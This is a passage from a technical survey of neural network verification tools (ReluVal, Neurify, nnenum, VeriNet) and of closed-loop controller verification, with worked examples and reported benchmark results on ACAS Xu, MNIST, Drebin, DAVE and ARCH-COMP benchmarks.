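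All three maps vary only one input. The number 262,144 is 2¹⁸, which corresponds to 18 halvings. Dividing all five inputs this finely would produce 2⁹⁰ sub-boxes, or about 10²⁷. ReluVal could discard large safe boxes early, but near the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs it would have to keep halving boxes down to the full resolution. In five dimensions, that boundary is generally a four-dimensional surface rather than a single point.

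### Images of handwritten digits

Wang and colleagues also tried ReluVal on a network that recognises handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images. The network has 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 512 neurons, and it labels 98.28% of the test images correctly. For each of 1,000 random images, ReluVal tried to prove that changing every pixel by up to a given number of grey levels could not alter the label. It succeeded for 956 images with a limit of 1 and for 721 with a limit of 2. The share dropped quickly towards zero as the limit rose to 5, and more runs timed out.

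The paper's introduction gives a different figure, 39.4% of 5,000 images for changes of up to 5. The two figures are consistent if the 5,000 are the same 1,000 images, each tested at five limits. There would then be 1,970 successes, 1,677 of them at the first two limits.

ReluVal cannot feasibly halve every pixel's interval even once, so the proofs at 1 and 2 grey levels must have needed cuts along only a few pixels, or none. In such a small box, most neurons keep one sign and their equations stay exact. As the box grows, more neurons become unstable and ReluVal replaces their equations with constants. On ACAS Xu, it can recover the lost precision by repeatedly cutting the five inputs, but with 784 inputs each cut narrows only a tiny part of what feeds a neuron.

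## Neurify: testing the solver's candidates and splitting neurons

*Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) introduced Neurify, a successor to ReluVal that bounds unstable neurons with sloping lines instead of constants and splits on neurons instead of inputs. Splitting on neurons requires a linear-program solver, which finds the point where a linear quantity is largest under linear constraints, or reports that no point satisfies them. When the solver cannot rule out a violation, it returns an input where one might occur, and Neurify runs the real network on that input.

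### Sloping lines in place of constants

Suppose the equation Eq gives a neuron's value before the ReLU, and Eq ranges from l to u over the region, with l < 0 < u. Neurify keeps the equation and scales it:

```
lower equation after the ReLU = u/(u − l) · Eq
upper equation after the ReLU = u/(u − l) · (Eq − l)
```

The two lines are parallel and the ReLU lies between them. Fast-Lin, from the same year, uses the same pair. Each line is at most −u·l/(u − l) from the ReLU, whereas ReluVal's constant can be off by u. For the range [−1, 1], the maximum error falls from 1 to 0.5. Wang and colleagues prove that no other straight-line upper or lower bound has a smaller maximum error.

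Because the inputs remain in the equations, their terms can still cancel in later layers. On the |x| network with X = [−1, 1], the upper equations of the two neurons are ½x + ½ and −½x + ½, which add up to 1, and the lower equations add up to 0. This gives the exact output range, [0, 1], so Neurify proves "the output is at most 1.1" without splitting.

The cancellation is often only partial. In the earlier example where v = ReLU(x) and the output is 2v − v, ReluVal computed the range [−1, 2]. The sloping lines give [−1, 1.5], while the true range is [0, 1]. The upper bound uses v's upper line for the term 2v and its lower line for −v, so the gap between the lines remains in the bound.

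Liu and colleagues point out that Neurify's bounds can be looser than ReluVal's in places, because the lower line dips below zero. For a single ReLU on [−1, 1], Neurify's lower bound is −0.5 and ReluVal's is 0. But Wang and colleagues found that, on average, the sloping lines removed 59.64% more of the overestimate than ReluVal's symbolic intervals did.

In deeper layers, a neuron's lower and upper equations usually differ. Neurify computes a separate range for each equation and uses it to choose that equation's slope, which gives smaller errors than using one slope for both. It leaves the upper equation unchanged if it is never negative, and replaces the lower equation with 0 if it is never positive.

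### Splitting a neuron instead of an input

All of the remaining error comes from unstable neurons, since the equations are exact in a network that has none. Neurify therefore picks an unstable neuron and, like Reluplex, treats the cases Eq ≤ 0 and Eq > 0 separately, so the neuron needs no relaxation in either. Splitting all n unstable neurons produces at most 2ⁿ cases, each with exact bounds, which makes the method complete in principle.

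The network that defeated ReluVal's halving shows the difference:

```
f(x) = ReLU(x − ⅓) − ReLU(⅓ − x) − ReLU(x) + ⅓,   X = [0, 1]
```

Splitting on the first neuron cuts the interval at ⅓, which repeated halving never does. On each side of the cut, the network is linear and its terms cancel to 0, which proves the property "the output is at most 0".

Each split adds a linear inequality to the description of the region, so the region is no longer a box. In a box, we can maximise an equation by setting each input to one endpoint of its interval. With an added constraint such as 2x − 3y > 0, that combination of endpoints may lie outside the region, so Neurify needs the solver.

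In *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search* (2020), which introduced the verifier VeriNet, Henriksen and Lomuscio explain that these linear programs stay simple because the output equations contain only the network's inputs. The solver therefore needs no variables for hidden neurons, whereas Reluplex gives every ReLU two variables.

### One round of the search

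A round of Neurify's search has four steps:

1. Propagate the equations through the network to get a lower and an upper equation for each output.
2. For each inequality in the property, ask the solver for an input in the region where the relaxed output breaks it. If there is no such input for any inequality, the property holds on the region.
3. Otherwise, run the real network on the solver's input, the *candidate*. If the output breaks the property, the candidate is a counterexample and the search ends.
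4. If the output satisfies the property, the candidate is *spurious*. Split on an unstable neuron and repeat the round on each part.

For an image classifier, step 2 looks for an input where the lower equation for the correct label's score falls below the upper equation for another label's score.

A poster by Wang and colleagues contains a network small enough to work through by hand. Its inputs x and y lie in [0, 1], its hidden neurons compute A = 2x − 3y and B = x + 4y, and its output, ReLU(A) + ReLU(B), must not exceed 5.5. B is never negative, but A ranges from −3 to 2 and needs a relaxation. Its upper line has slope 2/5, which gives

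```
f ≤ 0.4·(2x − 3y + 3) + (x + 4y) = 1.8x + 2.8y + 1.2
```

The right-hand side is largest at x = y = 1, where it equals 5.8. This is above the limit of 5.5, so the solver returns (1, 1) as a candidate. The real network outputs only 5 there, because A is −1 and its ReLU outputs 0, while the relaxation allows 0.8. The candidate is therefore spurious, so Neurify splits on A. If A is inactive, the output is x + 4y, which is at most 5. If A is active, the output is 3x + y with 2x − 3y > 0, so y is below ⅔ and the output is below 3⅔. Neither case reaches 5.5, so the property holds.

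On the |x| network, the false property "the output is at most 0.9" leads to a counterexample in two rounds:

| Region | Upper equation | Candidate | Real output | Result |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | spurious |
| 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | x | 1 | 1 | counterexample |

In the first round, the upper equation is the constant 1, so every input in the box violates the relaxed property by the same amount. The solver may return any of them, including x = 0. Splitting on the first neuron then restricts x to one side of zero. In the half with x ≥ 0, the second neuron's value before the ReLU is −x, which is never positive, so that neuron is inactive. The upper equation becomes x, and the solver maximises it at x = 1.

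### Why tighter bounds give better candidates

A candidate's relaxed output is its real output plus the overestimate at that point. If the relaxed output exceeds the limit by more than the overestimate, the real output exceeds the limit too. In the poster's example, the relaxed output exceeded the limit by 0.3, but the overestimate at (1, 1) was 0.8, so the candidate was spurious. Tighter lines and further splits both reduce the overestimate, and once it reaches zero, every candidate is a counterexample.

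The overestimate at the candidate matters most here. In the first round on |x|, the upper bound of 1 equals the network's maximum, so it is as tight as possible. But the overestimate at individual inputs ranges from 0 at the ends of the interval to 1 in the middle, and the solver may pick any of these inputs as its candidate because the upper equation equals 1 at all of them.

To compare Neurify with the Carlini-Wagner attack at finding counterexamples, Wang and colleagues ran the attack on 60 MNIST cases that Neurify had shown to be violated. The attack found a violation in 43% of them with 5 random starting points and in 47% with 20. The test favours Neurify because it includes only cases on which Neurify succeeded. VeriNet, which adds a gradient search starting from spurious candidates, later found several violations in cases where Neurify had timed out.

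### Which neuron to split

ReluVal computes how strongly the output can respond to each input. Neurify computes the same kind of gradient for each unstable neuron and splits on the one with the largest. Stable neurons are never eligible, which avoids a weakness of the smear score. In the earlier example

```
f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(5x₁) + ReLU(2x₂) − ReLU(x₂),   x₁ in [1, 3],  x₂ in [−1, 1]
```

ReluVal's score leads it to cut along x₁, which doesn't help. Neurify can split only on the second or third neuron, and either split divides the region at x₂ = 0 and makes all the bounds exact.

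Liu and colleagues' version of Neurify multiplies the gradient by the width of the neuron's range, so that a neuron with a large gradient but a tiny range is not split first. Neither rule uses the spurious candidate, but *PEREGRiNN* (2020) introduced a verifier of the same name that does. At the solver's solution, it measures how far each neuron's relaxed value lies from a value the real ReLU could produce, and treats the neuron with the largest distance as the most problematic. In the poster's example, that distance is 0.8 for A and zero for B. PEREGRiNN was on average 1.4 times as fast as Neurify at proving robustness on MNIST.

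Liu and colleagues also split each neuron three ways, while the original paper splits it two ways. For simplicity, the original paper describes a neuron's input by a single equation. In deeper layers, the lower equation may be negative at an input where the upper equation is positive, which leaves the neuron's state there undetermined. Liu and colleagues treat such inputs as a third case, in which the lower equation becomes 0 and the upper one stays unchanged. Neither equation then needs a new sloping line, but the gap between them remains. In the first hidden layer the two equations are the same, so the third case covers only the inputs where they equal 0.

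The program that Wang and colleagues released chooses neurons differently again. Henriksen and Lomuscio found that it works through the layers in order and splits every eligible neuron in one layer before moving to the next. The advantage of starting with the first layer is that its equations are exact, so splitting its neurons adds exact constraints.

Convolutional networks begin with layers that apply small filters across an image. When splitting neurons, the released program skips those layers and starts with the later, fully connected ones, so it is incomplete on these networks. Henriksen (2019), a master's thesis with the same title as the later paper, found that the program also treated inexact equations as exact when adding split constraints in these networks. This could remove valid inputs from the search, so Henriksen corrected it before running any comparisons. The faulty code used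 a newer bound-propagation method than the 2018 paper, so the error may not have affected that paper's results.

### Results on nine kinds of network

Wang and colleagues ran Neurify on a machine with 8 processor cores and allowed up to an hour per case. The networks ranged from ACAS Xu to DAVE, which steers a car from camera images.

| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | Proved | Violated | Timed out | Share timed out |
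|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 141 | 37 | 0 | 0% |
| MNIST, small | 784 | 48 | 267 | 233 | 0 | 0% |
| MNIST, medium | 784 | 100 | 271 | 194 | 35 | 7% |
| MNIST, large | 784 | 1,024 | 322 | 41 | 137 | 27% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 784 | 4,804 | 476 | 91 | 233 | 29% |
| Drebin, small | 545,334 | 100 | 458 | 21 | 21 | 4% |
| Drebin, medium | 545,334 | 210 | 437 | 22 | 41 | 8% |
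| Drebin, large | 545,334 | 400 | 297 | 27 | 176 | 35% |
| DAVE | 30,000 | 10,276 | 80 | 82 | 58 | 26% |

The paper's summary lists 91 cases as proved and 476 as violated for the convolutional MNIST network, but its detailed results add up to the reverse. The summary appears to have swapped the two numbers, so the table above gives 476 proved and 91 violated. The summary and detailed results also disagree on Drebin. The detailed results list most cases as violated, with fewer violations as the limit on changes grows. That cannot be right for a fixed set of apps, because any violation within a small limit is also within a larger one. The table therefore uses the summary figures for Drebin.

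On ACAS Xu, Neurify was faster than ReluVal on every property except property 12, where it took 0.13 seconds and ReluVal took 0.104. Wang and colleagues report an average speed-up of 20 times, but the mean of their speed-ups for the 15 properties is about 16 and the median about 10. Neurify's total running time is about a ninth of ReluVal's. The largest speed-up was 45 times, on property 11. Property 2 still took Neurify more than four and a half hours.

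Henriksen reports that the program used for the ACAS Xu experiments still split the input box, much as ReluVal does, so this speed-up is not evidence for neuron splitting. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to the sloping lines. Henriksen suggests that splitting works best in small layers. If so, splitting the five inputs of ACAS Xu works better than splitting neurons in its hidden layers, which have 50 neurons each.

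Neuron splitting matters more on the MNIST networks, where ReluVal always timed out once each pixel could change by 5 or more grey levels. Neurify settled every case on the smallest network. On the larger ones, its success depended heavily on the size of the allowed change, as the results for 100 images on the convolutional network show:

| Largest change per pixel | Proved | Violated | Timed out |
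|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 98 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 98 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 93 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 86 | 2 | 12 |
| 10 | 1 | 9 | 90 |
| 15 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| 25 | 0 | 55 | 45 |

As the size of the allowed change grows, the share of settled cases falls from 100% to 10% and then rises to 55%. Small changes leave most neurons stable, so the bounds are tight enough for a proof. Large changes usually allow real violations, which are common enough that the solver's candidates often include one. At medium sizes, the bounds are too loose for a proof, and violations are either absent or too rare to find easily. Neurify then has to keep splitting, and Wang and colleagues found that its running time grows exponentially with the depth of the search.

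Results on the large fully connected MNIST network suggest that Neurify can time out at a medium perturbation limit even when the answer is easy to find. It found violations for 8 of 100 images at a limit of 5 grey levels, but for only 6 at a limit of 10. An input within 5 grey levels of an image is also within 10, so if these were the same images, Neurify missed at least two violations at the larger limit that its counterexamples from the smaller limit would have proved.

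### Drebin and DAVE

The Drebin networks classify Android apps as malicious or benign from 545,334 yes-or-no features. The property to verify is that adding permissions to a malicious app, without changing what it does, never makes the network classify it as benign. Halving hundreds of thousands of inputs one at a time would be impractical, but these networks have only 100 to 400 ReLUs to split. The problem is also easier than the input count suggests, because only permissions may change, so most of the features presumably stay fixed.

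For DAVE, the property is that the steering direction stays within 30 degrees of the network's original output. Wang and colleagues limited how much each pixel could change independently and tested 10 random images at each limit. At a limit of 1, Neurify proved the property for five images and timed out on the other five. At a limit of 2, it proved one, found violations for two and timed out on seven. By a limit of 8, it found a violation for every image. DAVE therefore follows the same U-shaped curve, but the difficult limits are smaller.

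Neurify handled larger changes when they affected the whole image uniformly. It proved the property for all 10 images when brightness could change by up to 10, and for three when it could change by up to 70. Neurify does not split neurons for such properties. A single number describes the change to every pixel, so Neurify splits that number's range in half instead. The search is then one-dimensional even though the network has 30,000 inputs, and ReluVal's approach works well in one dimension. The proofs for independent pixel changes are stronger evidence that Neurify can cope with many inputs, but on DAVE they cover only changes of 1 or 2.

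### Separating the two changes

Wang and colleagues found that the sloping lines cut the average width of the output range by a little over half, compared with plain interval arithmetic, on all three fully connected MNIST networks. On the largest network, the average width fell from 1,271 to 624. ReluVal's symbolic intervals would also achieve part of that reduction, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the sloping lines.

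A second test separates the effect of the sloping lines from that of splitting neurons. Wang and colleagues added the sloping lines to ReluVal but kept its input splitting. They ran this version, the original ReluVal and Neurify on 100 images, with a limit of 600 seconds per case. The modified ReluVal settled about 15% more cases than the original. Neurify, which also splits neurons, settled up to 65% more, though the paper describes this figure as both "up to" and "on average" and doesn't make clear which version of ReluVal is the baseline. The modified ReluVal still usually timed out when the allowed change was large, so better bounds alone did not solve the problem of having too many inputs.

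On the convolutional network, Wang and colleagues compared the sloping lines alone with the full method, which adds neuron splitting and the solver. These are the numbers of images out of 100 that timed out:

| Largest change per pixel | Sloping lines alone | Full method | Additional cases settled |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 4 | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| 5 | 58 | 12 | 46 |
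| 10 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| 15 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| 25 | 100 | 45 | 55 |

The full method settled an average of 19 more images per limit. At a limit of 5, Neurify found only two violations, so at least 44 of the 46 additional answers are proofs. At a limit of 25, it proved nothing, so all 55 additional answers are counterexamples. The test added splitting and the solver together, so it cannot show how many of these counterexamples the solver would have found without splits.

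If the program behind these results skipped convolutional layers, as the released one does, it could split only 100 of the network's 4,804 ReLUs, because the other 4,704 are in those layers. Henriksen reran the corrected program on this network with 50 images per limit. It left 11 undecided at a limit of 5 and 45 at a limit of 10. None of these runs used the full hour allowed. The program had run out of neurons it was programmed to split, so more time would not have helped.

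Henriksen's results for the fully connected network with 1,024 ReLUs differ more sharply from the original ones. Wang and colleagues reported proofs for 33 of 100 images at a limit of 10 grey levels and for 27 at a limit of 15. Henriksen's run of Neurify proved none of 49 images at either limit, although it found violations for 14 at the first and 22 at the second. The choice of images is very unlikely to explain such a large gap. Part of it could come from changes to the released program since the original experiments, or from the number of parallel threads, which Henriksen had to reduce to 7 and then 4 to avoid running out of memory.

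## nnenum: searching while computing the reachable set

Once Neurify has split every unstable neuron, each remaining case is a linear network and its bounds are exact. A verifier that works through all these cases obtains the exact reachable set as a collection of pieces. nnenum, which Stanley Bak developed at Stony Brook University, builds the pieces one at a time and checks each against the property as soon as it is complete.

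### Star sets

Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, store each piece as a *star set*, which is the image of a polytope under a linear map. A polytope is a region described by linear inequalities. The star set consists of a vector c, a matrix G and a polytope P, and it contains the points

```
x = c + G·α,   for every α in P
```

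At the start, c is zero, G is the identity matrix and P is the input region X, so α is the network's input. Each row of c + G·α then gives one neuron's value as an equation in the inputs. Neurify uses similar equations but needs a lower and an upper one for each neuron, whereas one is enough here because nothing has been relaxed.

Verification needs three operations, and star sets support all of them without error:

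```
apply a layer's weights:   c ← W·c + b,   G ← W·G,   P unchanged
find the maximum of v·x:   v·c + the maximum of (v·G)·α over P
keep only d·x ≤ e:         add (d·G)·α ≤ e − d·c to P
```

The second operation is a linear program with only as many variables as the network has inputs, which is five for ACAS Xu, no matter how many neurons come before the layer.

At each ReLU, the algorithm checks which signs the neuron's value can take on the set. If the value is never negative, the set stays as it is. If it is never positive, the algorithm replaces the neuron's row in c and G with zeros. If both signs are possible, it copies the set, adds the constraint "value ≥ 0" to one copy and "value ≤ 0" to the other, and replaces the neuron's row with zeros in the second copy.

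On the |x| network with X = [−1, 1], the two neurons have the values α and −α before the ReLU. The first is unstable, so the set divides at α = 0. This also fixes the sign of the second neuron, so no further split is necessary:

| Piece | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 ≤ α ≤ 1 | α | 0 | α |
| −1 ≤ α ≤ 0 | 0 | −α | −α |

To check the property "the output is at most 0.9", we add the constraint "output > 0.9" to each piece. The first piece becomes 0.9 < α ≤ 1 and the second becomes −1 ≤ α < −0.9. Since α is the input, these two intervals are exactly the inputs that violate the property. ReluVal and Neurify returned only x = 1. If the limit is 1.1 instead, both pieces become empty, which proves the property.

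For larger networks, the unsafe region is a union of polytopes with exact boundaries. ReluVal needed 262,144 sub-boxes to approximate such a map along a single ACAS Xu input. But nnenum's published algorithm stops at the first unsafe piece, so it has to continue through the remaining pieces to find the whole unsafe region.

### Fewer and cheaper linear programs

Each piece corresponds to one combination of neuron states, and usually far fewer than the possible 2³⁰⁰ combinations occur. Bak and colleagues counted 484,555 pieces on one of the hardest ACAS Xu instances, property 2 on network 4-2. Their changes to the method reduce the work for each piece but not the number of pieces.

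The first change was to the order of the search. The original star-set method, in a Matlab tool called NNV, moves all pieces through one layer before starting on the next. nnenum searches depth-first, following one piece to the output before returning to the others. On the 180 instances of the first four ACAS Xu properties, this raised the number solved within ten minutes from about 90 to about 120. Most of the gain came from violated properties, where an early piece often contains a counterexample. Depth-first search also needs less memory to store waiting pieces.

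Bak (2020) explains in *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* that most of the remaining time went into linear programs that determine the sign of a neuron. The simplest approach solves two for each neuron, one for its minimum and one for its maximum. nnenum instead keeps one concrete input from the current piece and runs it through the network alongside the set. If a neuron is positive for that input, its maximum must be positive, so nnenum only needs a linear program for the minimum.

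A zonotope can often remove that one as well. A *zonotope* is a star set whose polytope is a box, so we can find a neuron's largest value on it without a solver, by setting each entry of α to one end of its interval. nnenum keeps a zonotope that contains the exact star set, so if a neuron has the same sign everywhere on the zonotope, it also has that sign everywhere on the star set.

A zonotope cannot incorporate the inequalities that splits add. If nnenum ignored them, the zonotope would become far too large after a few splits, so nnenum shrinks the zonotope's box to fit each new inequality. In the |x| network, the split at α ≥ 0 shrinks the box from [−1, 1] to [0, 1]. The second neuron's range then falls from [−1, 1] to [−1, 0], so nnenum can determine that the neuron is inactive without solving a linear program. A more exact version uses linear programs to find the smallest possible box,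 but it usually took longer overall on ACAS Xu.

The times below, in seconds, show the effect of each change on three instances. Each row adds to the one above it.

| Version | Property 1, network 1-1 (holds) | Property 3, network 1-1 (holds) | Property 2, network 5-9 (violated) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Layer by layer | >600 | 561 | >600 |
| Depth-first | >600 | 526 | >600 |
| Minimum and maximum of each neuron | 399 | 232 | 477 |
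| One concrete run to save linear programs | 166 | 116 | 189 |
| Zonotope check | 159 | 80 | 218 |
| Bounds for a whole layer at once | 129 | 58 | 163 |
| Shrinking the zonotope | 50 | 58 | 61 |
| 12 threads | 10 | 12 | 1 |

The zonotope check alone barely speeds up the harder instances, and slows one of them down, because the zonotope is too loose. Shrinking the zonotope makes the check worthwhile. The violated instance runs 61 times faster with 12 threads on a laptop with six physical cores, which is more than the extra computing power can explain. The threads probably began in different parts of the search, and one of them reached a violation early.

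### Enumeration against other verifiers

Bak and colleagues compared the 12-thread version with NNV, Neurify and Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. Their tables give these numbers of instances solved within ten minutes:

| Property | nnenum | Neurify | Marabou | NNV |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 45 | 45 | 15 | 0 |
| 2 | 45 | 38 | 24 | 0 |
| 3 | 45 | 45 | 32 | 45 |
| 4 | 45 | 45 | 41 | 45 |
| Total | 180 | 173 | 112 | 90 |

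Neurify was faster than nnenum on all 45 networks for property 1, taking about 280 seconds in total against nnenum's 4,700. This property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below 1,500, and on network 1-1 the score never reaches 1. Even very loose bounds can prove the property in that case, while enumeration has to visit every piece however far the outputs are from the limit.

On property 3, which is harder to prove with loose bounds, nnenum was faster, taking about 93 seconds in total compared with about 450 for Neurify. Neurify timed out on seven instances of property 2. The property was violated in five of these, and nnenum found a counterexample for each within 24 seconds. Neurify was faster in total on property 4, but nnenum's times include about 0.6 seconds per instance to start Python.

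Results on the remaining properties are also mixed. On property 9, nnenum took 88 seconds, Neurify 393, NNV 12,576 and Marabou 15,235. NNV and nnenum explored the same 338,600 pieces, so nearly all of the difference between them comes from the time spent per piece. Property 7 covers the whole input space, and nnenum went through hundreds of millions of pieces before it found a violation. That took 5,948 seconds, compared with 804 for Neurify.

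These results weaken the assumption that exact enumeration must be slower than bounding and splitting, at least on networks of this size. Bak and colleagues consider enumeration the wrong approach for image networks with thousands of neurons because the number of pieces grows too quickly, although they could analyse some of these networks for small perturbations.

### Over-approximating before splitting

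nnenum can also relax an unstable neuron instead of splitting it. For a neuron whose value lies between l and u, the tightest such relaxation is a triangle with the ReLU as its two lower sides and a straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u) as its upper side. A star set can represent the triangle exactly by adding one variable and a few inequalities. A zonotope can only represent a parallelogram around it, like the area between Neurify's two lines, but it avoids linear programs.

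When NNV relaxed every unstable neuron once, without splitting any, it proved only 68 of the 180 ACAS Xu instances, and exact enumeration also settled those 68 quickly. The later version of nnenum therefore combines the two methods, trying to prove the property with relaxations and splitting a neuron when they fail. According to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022), nnenum uses three types of zonotope as well as star sets with triangle relaxations.

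This combination resembles the ordinary loop of bounding and splitting, but in *nnenum* (2021), Bak reports that applying that loop directly made verification slower. The reason is a cascade of errors. Relaxing one neuron widens the ranges of later neurons, some of which then appear unstable although they never change sign. Relaxing those adds more error. A small network shows the effect:

```
u = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − ½)
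f(x) = ReLU(u − 0.6),   X = [−1, 1]
```

The value u never exceeds ½, so the last neuron is always inactive and the output is always 0. Suppose the property is "the output is at most 0.1". At x = ½, the triangle for the first neuron allows a value of 0.75 while the second neuron may be 0, so u can reach 0.75 and the last neuron's input appears to reach 0.15. The last neuron then looks unstable, and the relaxed output exceeds the limit. Splitting on the first neuron solves the problem, but splitting on the last neuron doesn't, because its active case still allows an output of 0.15.

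Bak's *execution-guided over-approximation* starts with one concrete run, which fixes the state of every neuron, and widens the set around that run for as long as the relaxed network still satisfies the property. Refinement usually goes in the opposite direction, from a coarse relaxation of the whole region to more exact ones.

In the example, the first neuron is active at x = 0.25 and the other two are inactive. These states hold for x between 0 and ½, where the output is exactly 0. Relaxing the second neuron instead of fixing its state widens the set to [0, 1]. On this set u is still at most ½, so the last neuron stays inactive and the proof succeeds. Widening the set to [−1, 1] would repeat the relaxation that failed earlier, so the verifier keeps [0, 1] and proves [−1, 0] separately, covering the network's three linear pieces with two proofs.

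Starting from a run limits the cascade of relaxation error because the first set contains none. But on easy properties, such as ACAS Xu's first, a coarse bound can settle a large region at once, so a search that begins with a small set does unnecessary work. Making a quick attempt on the large set first avoids some of this work.

In the first international competition for these tools in 2020, *nnenum* outperformed every other entrant on ACAS Xu, sometimes by orders of magnitude. Its developers have since made it more similar to its rivals. By 2024 it could also propagate one lower and one upper bound per neuron, as CROWN does, according to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024).

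### Networks in a feedback loop

For many properties, we only need a verdict of "holds" or a counterexample, and the reachable set is just a means of getting it. When a network controls a physical system, we need the reachable set itself. The network reads the system's state and chooses an action, which changes the state it reads next. To check whether the system stays safe for 20 steps, a verifier needs the set of possible states after each step as the input region for the next.

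Any error in these sets carries over. Consider a system with one number x as its state, and a controller that computes

```
u = ½·ReLU(x) − ½·ReLU(−x) = x/2
next state = x − u
```

The controller halves the state at every step, so if x starts in [−1, 1], it is within a millionth of zero after 20 steps. If a verifier keeps only the interval [−½, ½] for u, it has to allow x = 1 together with u = −½, and the next state appears to lie in [−1.5, 1.5]. After 20 steps the interval is about [−3,300, 3,300]. This is the dependency problem again, between the state and the action. Star sets avoid it here because they express both in terms of the same α, with x = α and u = α/2, so the next state is α/2.

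ACAS Xu is part of such a loop. The properties discussed so far concern a single piece of advice, but a pilot cares whether the aircraft come too close after a whole series. *Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers* (Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues) addresses this by alternating between nnenum, which verifies the network's decision, and the Verse toolkit, which computes the aircraft's next states. A poster by Bak (2024), in *CAREER*, shows two unsafe closed-loop trajectories of ACAS Xu networks.

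### A double pendulum in the ARCH competition

Verifiers for feedback loops are compared annually at a workshop called ARCH. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth edition, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. In most of the benchmarks, the controller reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its action constant in between, while the system follows differential equations. These equations are usually nonlinear, so the tools use curved or polynomial sets for the physical system and bound propagation or zonotopes for the network.

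One benchmark is an inverted double pendulum, two connected links with a controller that applies a torque to each link to keep the pendulum upright. Its state has four numbers, the two angles and their speeds, and each starts anywhere between 1.0 and 1.3. The benchmark has two controllers. The "less robust" one must keep all four numbers between −1.7 and 2 for one second, and the "more robust" one must keep them between −1.5 and 1.5 for 0.4 seconds. Each controller acts 20 times during its period.

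The tools first run simulations. For the second controller, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both start the pendulum at the corner where all four numbers equal 1.3, and it leaves the safe range. JuliaReach detects this within 18 control periods, or 0.36 seconds of simulated time.

A simulated run is weaker evidence here than a run of a network alone, because a simulation only approximates the solution of the differential equations. CORA therefore repeats any violating run with reachability analysis, which encloses the true trajectory. JuliaReach uses such an enclosure from the start.

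For the first controller, the tools turn to reachable sets. CROWN-Reach divides the initial region into 5 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 225 boxes and computes the sets for each one separately. JuliaReach uses 2 × 2 × 3 × 6 = 72 boxes. With boxes this small, the sets stay inside the limits for all 20 steps. These were the results:

| Tool | Less robust controller | Time (s) | More robust controller | Time (s) |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
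| CORA | unknown | 5.6 | violated | 5.6 |
| CROWN-Reach | holds | 67.3 | violated | 1.2 |
| JuliaReach | holds | 824.7 | violated | 0.4 |

The fourth tool, immrax, reported no result for this benchmark. It also treats the controller as reacting continuously instead of at fixed intervals, so its systems differ slightly from the others'. On a single pendulum, immrax found a violation while the other three tools proved that the same requirement holds, and both results can be correct because the systems differ.

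As with ReluVal, splitting helps when the initial region has few dimensions, but better set representations can make it unnecessary. On a quadrotor benchmark, CROWN-Reach split the initial region into 1,024 boxes and took almost an hour. CORA, which uses a polynomial generalisation of zonotopes, finished in 33 seconds. JuliaReach could prove the property only for an initial region a hundredth as wide in each of the six varying dimensions.

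How a controller is trained also affects how long it takes to verify. One benchmark, in which a robot must avoid an obstacle, includes a controller trained in the ordinary way on single points and another trained on sets of states. CORA verified the set-trained controller in 2.3 seconds but took 412 seconds on the other because it had to split repeatedly.

All of these controllers have at most about a thousand neurons, far fewer than many networks that verifiers can analyse outside a control loop. The remaining failures come largely from the loop. On a spacecraft-docking benchmark, CORA's simulations stay stable but its reachable set grows too large to be useful, and no tool has solved the full version. In another benchmark, a controller balances a pole on a cart, acting every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds. Errors can build up over these 500 steps, and CORA succeeded only after shrinking the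 initial region to 40% of its width in each dimension.

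## VeriNet: gradient attacks inside the verifier

ReluVal and Neurify test an input in each region and split the region if that input satisfies the property, even though a counterexample may lie close by. VeriNet, a verifier that Patrick Henriksen and Alessio Lomuscio built at Imperial College London, searches for one by following the network's gradient from each candidate counterexample that turns out to satisfy the property. It splits the region only if that search fails.

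### Projected gradient descent

The usual method for such a search is *projected gradient descent* (PGD). It needs a *loss*, a number that falls as the network comes closer to breaking the property. For the property "the output is at most 0.9", the loss can be 0.9 − f(x), which is negative exactly when x is a counterexample. For an image classifier, it can be the correct label's score minus another label's score. Each step moves the input in the direction in which the loss L falls fastest, then *projects* it, which means returning it to the nearest point of the allowed region:

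```
x ← project(x − η · ∇L(x))
```

Here η is the step size and ∇L(x) is the gradient of the loss. When the input region is a box, projection moves any coordinate that has left its interval to the nearer endpoint. If the search finds nothing after a set number of steps, it can restart from another random input.

On the |x| network with X = [−1, 1], a search that starts at 0.3 with η = 0.25 moves to 0.55, then 0.8, then 1.05. Projection moves 1.05 back to 1, where the output is 1, above the limit of 0.9. A search that starts below 0 reaches −1 in the same way. A search that starts at exactly 0 never moves, because most software defines the slope of a ReLU at 0 as 0.

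A failed search proves nothing, because it says nothing about the inputs it did not visit. Suppose the box is [−0.5, 1] instead. Counterexamples still exist above 0.9, but a search that starts below zero climbs to −0.5, where the output is only 0.5, and stays there. A third of random starts fail in this way. Restarts solve the problem here, since five starts all fail only once in 243 attempts. They hardly help with this network:

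```
f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ − 4.9),   each input in [0, 1]
```

The output reaches 0.1 when every input is 1, so the property "the output is at most 0.05" is false. But the neuron is active only in a corner that fills about one twelve-millionth of the box. Everywhere else the slope is zero, so a gradient search that starts there cannot move. With a million random starts, there is still a 92% chance that all of them miss the corner.

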